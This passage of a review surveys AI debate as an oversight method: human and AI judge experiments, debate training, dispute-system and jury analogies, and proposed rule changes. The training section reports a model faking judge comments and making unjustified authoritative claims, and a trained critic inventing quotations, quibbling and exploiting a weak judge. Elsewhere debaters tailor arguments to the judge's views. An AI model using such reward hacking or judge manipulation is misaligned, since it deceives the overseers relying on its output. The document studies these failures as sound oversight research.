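The other experiments make it more likely that debate helped. Two more groups read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with others. With them included, accuracy among about 324 people rose from about 48% to 59%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. That is better than guessing but far from reliable. A person who reads two confident accounts of aviation policy usually can't check either one. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of all judges.

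Carro and colleagues produced the votes in the table by combining individual answers into groups of about three, not by running a separate experiment. If each person is right 61% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, a majority of three will be right about 66% of the time, which is roughly the result they got. Voting amplified the judges' existing tendency to be right or wrong, so groups did slightly worse than individuals before the debate and better afterward. Giving confident votes more weight produced the right answer in only two more of the 72 groups. In the group that tried discussing the debate with other judges, accuracy went from 63% to 62%.

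#### AI judges on the same questions

AI judges gained less from debate, partly because they were already right on most questions before it. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. Every large model tested this way was right at least 79% of the time after debate, well above the human figure, although the paper's title could suggest that people were the better judges.

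Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to hold true or false beliefs and had them discuss a debate in panels. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had a wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time. The gap was similar in panels of seven.

This is only weak evidence that false positions are more persuasive than true ones, which would be a problem for debate. In an analysis that accounted for the judges' confidence, the difference could have been due to chance. The instructions may also have made judges hold the false beliefs more firmly than the true ones. The pattern reversed in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, where 11% of minority judges abandoned a right answer and 28% corrected a wrong one.

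The stronger finding is that outnumbered judges tend to conform. In the panels of three copies, minority judges changed their answers 25% of the time and majority judges 8%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 54% and 5%. These results come from AI judges talking to one another after a debate, so they are not evidence about human juries or about whether lying debaters beat honest ones.

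### When a critic helps a weaker model

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its own solution. In debate, a critic also examined the solution and could agree or disagree with it.

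The study scored judges on how well they recognized both correct and incorrect solutions, giving the two equal weight.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7 or 14 points, depending on the judge's instructions |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 16 points |
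| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | No clear gain |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | No gain |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized the critic's opinion without testing it. In a sample of its correct rulings, gpt-oss-20B checked the solution 82% of the time after consultancy but only 31% after debate, so a second opinion seems to have made this judge check less often.

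Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the study cannot show which mattered more. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. But the explanation is plausible, and anyone planning to use debate could test for both conditions in advance.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. More talk alone did not help either, since a second consultant did not match the effect of a critic in the programming tasks.

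### Whether models argue better for what they believe

If debaters argue more persuasively for positions they believe, judges have an advantage when those beliefs are true. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether debaters do this, using 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They treated a model as believing an answer if it gave that answer consistently, including when they reworded the question. Four models then argued both sides, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

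All four models won more often when arguing for what they believed, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when another model compared individual arguments without being told who wrote them, it rated the ones that contradicted the writer's belief as clearer and more relevant.

A simpler explanation is that a debater arguing for its own belief may also be arguing for the judge's, since AI models learn from similar data and often share opinions. The judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time regardless of who was debating, which suggests that it had firm leanings or that one side was easier to defend. Either could make the believed position win even if sincerity had no effect.

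Even if sincerity does give debaters an advantage, it would not specifically help those who are right. A debater that sincerely believes something false, like the forensic experts who leaned toward the side they thought had hired them, would benefit just as much. The questions also had no correct answers, so the experiment could not measure whether judges became more accurate.

The models also often chose to argue for the judge's presumed view instead of their own when told that the judge was likely to disagree with them. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge favored the second speaker in nearly every pairing.

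### Letting the debaters change their minds

Some researchers think the competition itself is the problem. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared debate with a method in which two AI advisers try to settle their disagreement. The advisers look for the specific point that divides them, called the "crux", and either may adopt the other's answer.

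The test used 620 difficult questions that exactly one of two strong models had first answered correctly. In debate, each model had to keep defending its first answer. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers making separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |
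| The stronger adviser's first answer, without a judge | 64.6% |

Debate narrowed the choice to two answers, one of which was always right, so a judge guessing at random would score 50%. These judges did no better than that, so debate did not help them choose between the two.

Disagreement Resolution did better mainly because it left the judge little to decide. The advisers ended in agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% therefore measures how well the advisers corrected each other. On average, trusting the stronger adviser would have worked slightly better, although Disagreement Resolution beat the stronger adviser in one of the two pairs.

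Jiang and colleagues assume that both advisers are trying to find the truth. If the advisers share a mistake or want to deceive the judge, their agreement removes the warning a debate is meant to provide. The benefit also disappeared with stronger judges, and debate did about 3 points better with them.

### Why the results differ

Debate has helped judges most when it gave them information they lacked and could then check. The middle column of the table is a rough assessment of each setting.

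| Task and judge | Could the judge check the arguments? | Result of debate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a hidden text, people and AI models | Partly, from what debaters quoted | Better than consultancy |
| COVID-19 claims, people | Partly, from cited sources | Accuracy up 7 points, to 70% |
| Unfamiliar science, people | Rarely | Accuracy up about 10 points, to 59% |
| Code and puzzles, judges that checked | Yes | 7 to 16 points better than consultancy |
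| Code, judges that often didn't check | Yes, but often did not | No clear gain |
| Expert questions, very weak AI judges | Hardly at all | No better than a coin toss between two answers |

Experiments with hidden texts test judges who lack information, but a judge who hasn't read a story may understand a quotation from it perfectly well. Overseeing an AI more capable than its judge would often involve a harder problem, in which the judge lacks the ability to evaluate the arguments. For example, a judge who can't do graduate physics gains little from hearing two physicists disagree.

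The gap can also be too small. A judge that already knows the answer, like Claude Sonnet 4 on the science questions, has little to learn and can still be misled. A critic no better than the judge adds only another opinion. This fits Kenton and colleagues' 2024 results, in which debate could do harm when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

Some of the disagreement comes from what debate is compared with. A consultant that must defend a random answer is wrong half the time, so debate can beat consultancy more easily than it can beat a judge working alone. Rahman and colleagues found a 10-point advantage for debate over consultancy, but only a 7-point gain over the judges' own first answers. Elasky and colleagues let the consultant defend its own solution, which is a fairer comparison and makes their gains more impressive.

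### Training a model against a judge

None of these experiments trained the debaters. Training is a harder test, because a model rewarded by a judge can learn judge hacking, which AI researchers usually discuss as a form of reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent prevents reward hacking. The Google DeepMind team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. One copy of the model, Alice, wrote a solution. In debate, another copy, Bob, wrote a critique. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining share. Except in one comparison run, the researchers used the known correct answers only to measure accuracy.

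| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who sees only Alice's solution | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge who also sees Bob's critique | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| The correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy leveled off |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers, but that gap was less than 5 points. Debate's steadiness as training continues matters more. Without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training a method whose accuracy peaks and then falls, so such a method is hard to use safely.

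Without an opponent, Alice learned to write fake comments from the judge or from Bob, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. She also declared problems flawed and made unjustified claims with great authority. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the debate, most of Alice's tricks disappeared, though she still took shortcuts.

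Bob then learned his own tricks. In one version, his instructions were to confirm correct solutions and criticize only serious flaws, but his reward came from convincing the judge that Alice was wrong. Late in training, he followed the reward and rarely conceded. He found real gaps in her reasoning but also quibbled about the wording of problems. Against a deliberately weakened judge, he invented quotations. In early runs without a length limit, he won almost every debate with long critiques, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers had to limit his critiques to 50 to 150 words, which also left him less room to explain a subtle mistake.

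In their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They accept that he may lie, because only Alice's first answer matters after training. The results partly support this approach, since Alice improved. But its aim is more modest than the 2018 hope that honesty would be the best strategy for both debaters.

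With the weakened judge, letting Alice rebut Bob nearly restored the accuracy that debate achieved with the normal judge. This seems to conflict with the finding of Elasky and colleagues that rebuttals add nothing. The results probably differ because their critics had not been trained in a way that rewards bluffing, so there was less for a rebuttal to correct.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a study by Wells and colleagues from the same year, in which debate training improved accuracy but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. They suggest that the problems in that study were too easy for the models, so the models had less to learn about mathematics. Both studies used mathematics problems, which a judge can in principle solve. The DeepMind judge could solve about 67% of them alone, so it was not far behind the model it was judging.

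Another experiment suggests that the judge limits how much an honest critic can achieve. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whether that meant supporting or opposing Alice. He made slow progress, but when they instead trained him to classify her solutions himself, he learned much more easily and became accurate.

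## What the dispute and jury evidence implies for AI debate

If the judge limits what debate can achieve, evidence about judges is useful even when it comes from outside AI. UMA, Kleros and jury trials supply thousands of rulings by people who heard two sides argue, though these systems only loosely resemble AI debate.

| Dispute system | AI debate | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trader who argues for an answer | Debater | A trader can profit by selling early; a debater gains only by winning |
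| Bond | Cost of arguing | The basic design charges nothing for a weak argument |
| Token holder or juror | Debate judge | A token holder may have bet on the answer |
| Pay for matching the majority | Training of the judge | Researchers can train a judge on known answers |
| Appeal to a larger panel | Review by a stronger judge | A larger panel may be no more capable |

Training an AI judge can resemble paying jurors to vote with the majority more closely than it appears from the table. People are too slow to judge every debate in a large training run, so a developer might train a model to predict human verdicts and use it as the judge. That model would be rewarded for agreeing with people, much as a Kleros juror earns fees by agreeing with other jurors, and it would copy the mistakes in the human verdicts.

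### Persuading voters and owning votes

UMA's outcomes are hard to learn from mainly because a side can win by owning votes as well as by persuading voters. In most of the disputes that Barron's sampled, at least one voter had bet on the market, and all of those voters backed the answer that would pay them.

Suppose people who have bet on Yes hold 30% of the staked tokens and will vote Yes whatever anyone argues. With full turnout, Yes needs half of the remaining tokens to reach the required 65%, while No needs 93% of them. If Yes wins, its arguments will seem to have been more persuasive, even if the voters who were open to persuasion split evenly.

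UMA's rulings are therefore better evidence about judges with a stake than about persuasive arguments. Kleros is somewhat closer to AI debate because it draws jurors at random, though it still pays them to match the majority. Ordinary juries are closer still, since jurors have no bet on the verdict and no reward for agreeing.

AI debate also allows controls that are impossible in a real trial. Both debaters can be copies of one model, so neither side has the more skilled advocate. Researchers can make the debaters swap sides, repeat a debate before a judge with no memory of the first one, and choose questions whose answers they know or will learn later.

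Training creates a difference in the other direction. A trial lawyer faces a new jury each time and may never learn why the last one acquitted. A debater in training may face the same judge many thousands of times, and training reinforces whatever wins. For this reason, Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, want to know how well judges perform when the debaters are already good at winning. Error rates from ordinary trials probably underestimate how often judges would err in that setting.

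### Doubts about courts and markets as models

Courts may have lessons for AI debate because they have long experience with high-stakes arguments about facts. *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* (O'Keefe, 2020) points out that American federal courts admit relevant evidence by default but can exclude it when the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Developers could train debaters to avoid similar arguments, or have a mediator remove them before the judge sees them.

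A commenter on the essay doubted that the rules of evidence had evolved to help courts find the truth, since the rules might serve other purposes of the legal system and the people who wrote them might have been wrong about what misleads jurors. O'Keefe replied that finding the truth is the rules' stated aim and explains most of them, apart from exceptions such as the confidentiality of talks between lawyer and client. That reply addresses the doubt about purpose better than the doubt about jurors, because a rule meant to help find the truth can still exclude the wrong evidence. Another respondent noted that evidence law is specialized to questions of guilt or innocence and may not carry over to other subjects, but expected that some lessons would.

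Elasky and colleagues list "market making", which Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020, among the richer methods of oversight. In that proposal, one model predicts what a person will eventually conclude while another looks for information that would change the conclusion. UMA's traders also end up predicting what the judges will decide, and their prices followed Polymarket's clarification in the Strategy dispute more closely than the company's filing. A market that pays according to the judge's conclusion would reproduce the judge's errors.

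Jiang and colleagues object to contests more generally, because adversarial persuasion "demands high judge capability". They want the advisers to reduce a disagreement to a simple point that a weak judge can verify. The dispute evidence supports their objection, since UMA's voters handle dates easily but struggle with words like "suit". It is also a reason for caution about their proposal, because narrowing the suit dispute would have left voters with a question about what the word means and no fact to verify.

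### What a safety case needs from its judges

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) outlined one based on debate. They imagine an AI company using an AI agent for research in an offline data center, which the company resets after each task. Debate would train the agent to give correct answers, and further training during use would keep it from drifting.

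Buhl and colleagues' argument makes three main assumptions besides the limited setting. Training must not miss winning strategies that the model is deliberately avoiding. Debaters must not be able to win with obfuscated arguments. The human judgments behind the reward must also be good enough, an assumption they call "good human input".

Buhl and colleagues thought a new protocol would deal with obfuscated arguments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues published it a month later as prover-estimator debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that the protocol's guarantees still hold only on average, and for a weaker kind of equilibrium than earlier work used. Buhl and colleagues also expected human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case, and a better protocol does not by itself provide that input.

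A judge who errs at random will sometimes reward a false answer, but those errors should cancel out over many debates. If the judge errs systematically, always falling for the same trick, the debaters learn to use that trick.

The difference also matters for their plan to check finished research. The company would use a paper only if it survived every one of several debates. If a false paper has a 20% chance of surviving each debate and the errors are independent, it has about a 0.03% chance of surviving five. If it survives because of a weakness that appears in every debate, five debates give no more protection than one. The rule would also reject some sound papers. With independent errors, a sound paper with a 90% chance of surviving each debate would survive all five only 59% of the time.

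Much of the jury evidence concerns systematic errors. Students in Pennington and Hastie's study favored whichever side presented its facts in the order of events, and a debater could easily learn to do that. Buhl and colleagues propose measuring such errors in test debates on questions with known answers. They concede that the results may not carry over to other questions and that nobody knows what level of error is low enough. They also suggest giving judges better tools, choosing the right number and type of judges, and letting debaters block claims on which people tend to be wrong.

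#### The case for studying judges first

Irving and Askell had asked for such research six years earlier. They expected debate to help strong judges reason better but to lead weak judges further into error, because debaters would exploit their weaknesses. If so, there might be a level of ability below which debate does harm. They wanted social scientists to find out whether people are above that level, whether training helps, and whether some people are "superjudges", just as some amateurs turned out to be unusually good forecasters.

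In one of their informal trials, two experts debated a question about computational complexity before a layperson, who misunderstood the question and so chose the liar. The honest expert never learned of the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In a second debate, on a different question, judges could interrupt to ask questions, and all of them picked the honest side. Kleros jurors, by contrast, cannot question the parties. Two debates prove little, but letting a judge ask questions takes little effort.

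In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that researchers still study human judgments too little, although alignment training depends on those judgments at every stage. They name five bottlenecks, including biased judgment, limited attention and a lack of the expertise to verify answers.

### The proposal for a diverse jury

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that juries could reduce judge hacking. In Carro and colleagues' summary of the argument, a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury may lower that risk. This is plausible because a trick would have to work on most of the jurors to win the debate. The jury needs to be diverse because judges with the same weakness would all fall for the same trick.

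Adding jurors can make a verdict less accurate, because a majority vote amplifies the jurors' tendency to be right or wrong. Among 101 independent judges who are each right 45% of the time, the majority is right only 16% of the time. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) describes the theorem behind this effect as resting "on a knife's edge". If a debater pushed the average juror's accuracy slightly below 50% on some question, a large jury would do worse than a single judge.

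Shared errors also limit what a jury can gain. Let ε be each judge's error rate, K the number of judges and ρ the correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of the panel's average error is then

(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

If the correlation between judges is 0.6, which is within the range Kota measured, a panel of three has 73% of the variance of a single judge. Even a panel of unlimited size would have 60%. In *SLMJury* (2026), which gives this formula, the best jury of three language models was right 89.61% of the time, just 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single model, at three times the cost.

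Carro and colleagues ran the first test of the jury proposal. They instructed about half of the AI judges to hold false beliefs, so accuracy started near 50%. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn from different models from 58% to 64%. Accuracy fell from 51% to 48% in panels of seven copies of one model, a change that could be due to chance. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not reliably improve accuracy.

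The diverse panels also had different demographic "personas", so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped. More importantly, the debaters argued statements the researchers had assigned and were not trained against these judges. Voudouris, Witte and Akata are concerned with the worst claims a debater could find, and this experiment did not look for those. A stronger test would be to train a debater against one judge until it wins with false answers, and then show those debates to other judges. If most false answers still win, a jury of those judges would add little protection.

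### Six changes to test

Each of the six proposals below is a rule for AI debate based on a practice or a failure from the dispute and jury evidence.

#### Exclude judges with a stake

*Selecting Proportional Juries* (2026) explains that American courts can already dismiss any number of potential jurors who cannot be unbiased. UMA has no such rule. In AI debate, a judge with a stake could be an employee whose company wants to release the model, or the model itself. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that training a language model on its own verdicts, without an answer key, can reward wrong answers for being convincing.

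If people with a stake know the most, as the UMA voter Scout argued, excluding them removes the best-informed judges. Excluding people also gives someone the power to choose the judges. In every American jurisdiction except Arizona, each side can strike some jurors without having to show that they are biased. Suppose 9 of 30 potential jurors belong to a minority and one side strikes six of them. The minority's share falls from 30% to 12.5%, which would undo the diversity a jury needs.

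An experiment could measure both effects by paying some judges a bonus if a randomly chosen side won and others a flat fee, with experts and novices in both groups. If experts with a bonus still outperformed novices without one, the result would support Scout's argument. If not, the exclusion is worth the lost expertise.

#### Record independent votes before discussion

In the human experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion after a debate did not improve the accuracy of the judges' separate answers. Among AI judges, requiring a consensus cut the panel's accuracy from 93% to 82% when two of three copies of a model were told to hold the true belief. Having judges vote separately before discussion would preserve the better answer.

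However, a juror who notices a flaw can help the others only by telling them, and mock juries remember far more facts together than their members do alone. The diverse AI panels also improved when they talked. Judges can record their votes before a discussion, but the designers must then decide whether the votes from before or after it count, and people may defend an early vote because they have committed to it.

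Researchers could settle the choice by recording both votes on questions with known answers and counting how many judges moved toward the truth and how many moved away. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, recommend storing each judge's reasons together with the full debate and its evidence. Those records would show whether judges who changed their minds had heard a new fact or only learned that they were outnumbered. A third group could read the other judges' reasons without seeing their votes, which might keep the information while reducing the pressure to agree with the majority.

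#### Allow "cannot be determined"

A judge who must pick a winner will pick one even when neither side has proved anything. UMA can return "unknown" and Kleros jurors can refuse to arbitrate. In AI debate, both answers may also be wrong. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael mentions that it is difficult to choose between two wrong answers in a way that pushes a model in the right direction.

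Irving and Askell call giving up on some questions "our most powerful intervention", because doing nothing is usually safe. Prover-estimator debate similarly returns no answer to unstable questions. A judge can also express degrees of doubt. Sam Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes rewarding debaters according to the judge's confidence, so a judge who is 75% sure of one answer gives that side a small reward and the other a small penalty.

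However, a debater with a weak case would then have a reason to cause confusion. Suppose a debater gains 1 point for a win, loses 1 for a loss and gets nothing for an undecided debate. A debater with a 30% chance of winning expects to lose 0.4 points, so it does better by making the question look unanswerable. One remedy is to put the burden of proof on the side asking for the riskier decision. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* describes an old rule from the Mishnah, the collection of Jewish law, that let a court acquit by a majority of one but required a majority of two to convict. If a debate decides whether an AI may act, "cannot be determined" could mean that the AI may not act. But a hostile critic could then block useful work by confusing the judge.

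A test should therefore mix answerable and unanswerable questions and run throughout training. The rule works if judges use the third option mainly on the unanswerable questions. If judges use it more and more on answerable questions, the debaters have learned to confuse them.

#### Equalize the advocates or swap their sides

The studies of lawyers and of AI judges both found that a better advocate can win without better evidence. AI debate can largely remove this advantage by having the debaters swap sides and averaging the results. Suppose the evidence favors answer A by two to one and the better debater triples its side's odds. A wins 86% of the time when the better debater argues for it and 40% when the worse one does. The average, 63%, is close to the 67% that the evidence alone would produce.

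However, one answer can be easier to defend even when the debaters are equally skilled. A simple story may support the false answer while the true one needs a statistical argument, and swapping the debaters does not remove that advantage. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so both may miss the most important mistake.

Researchers should measure how often the true answer wins between equally skilled debaters as both become more skilled. In early experiments with texts hidden from the judges, judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but they could check quotations. Researchers should repeat the comparison on questions where judges can check very little. If the true answer wins less often there as skill rises, matching the debaters' skill is not enough to keep judges accurate.

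#### Allow an appeal to a costlier judge

The larger panel that hears a Kleros appeal normally comes from the same pool as the first panel and tends to share its mistakes. An appeal in AI debate could instead go to a better judge, such as an expert with a day to work or a stronger model. According to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post on the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, judges in the model pairings where debate failed made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did try to check a solution. A stronger judge should catch many of those mistakes.

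The cost would be manageable if appeals were rare. If the better judge costs 20 times as much and hears 5% of cases, the average cost per case doubles. Debaters have no money to lose, so every loser would appeal unless the rules had a substitute for the bond, such as a limited number of appeals or a larger penalty for losing one.

A stronger judge may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three higher-tier language models on cases that a specialized grading model had confidently got wrong. Their median answer repeated the error in 82 of 83 cases. The paper counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the dataset's label, so some labels may be wrong instead. Even so, the result is a serious warning against appealing from one AI model to another.

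To find out whether appeals help, researchers should have a second judge decide a random sample of all cases, not only those the loser appealed, without seeing the first verdict. They could then count both the errors the second judge corrects and the correct verdicts it overturns.

#### Reward judges for being right

Where an answer will become known, researchers can pay judges for accuracy instead of agreement. A judge reports a probability x that answer A is right, then pays a penalty of (1 − x)² if it is and x² if it isn't. A judge who believes A with probability p expects a penalty of

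p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²,

which is smallest when x = p. The judge who was 90% sure of A, but earned more under majority pay by voting for B, would do best here by reporting 90%.

Researchers could check only one question in 20, chosen at random afterward, and keep the average incentive the same by multiplying the penalty by 20. For the checks, they could use mathematics problems with known answers, like those that Kenton and colleagues used.

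But debate is meant for questions nobody can check. Irving and Askell note that if a source of truth existed, developers would train the model on it directly. A judge who learns to judge mathematics accurately may be no better at spotting a misleading argument about biology, and debaters who can recognize the checkable questions could mislead judges only on the rest.

Researchers could test this with questions whose answers exist but are hidden from everyone in the experiment. In one subject, they would reward one group of judges for accuracy and another for matching the majority. They would then compare the two groups in a second subject, without any reward. Questions about events a few months away would also work, because neither the judges nor the debaters could have seen the answers.
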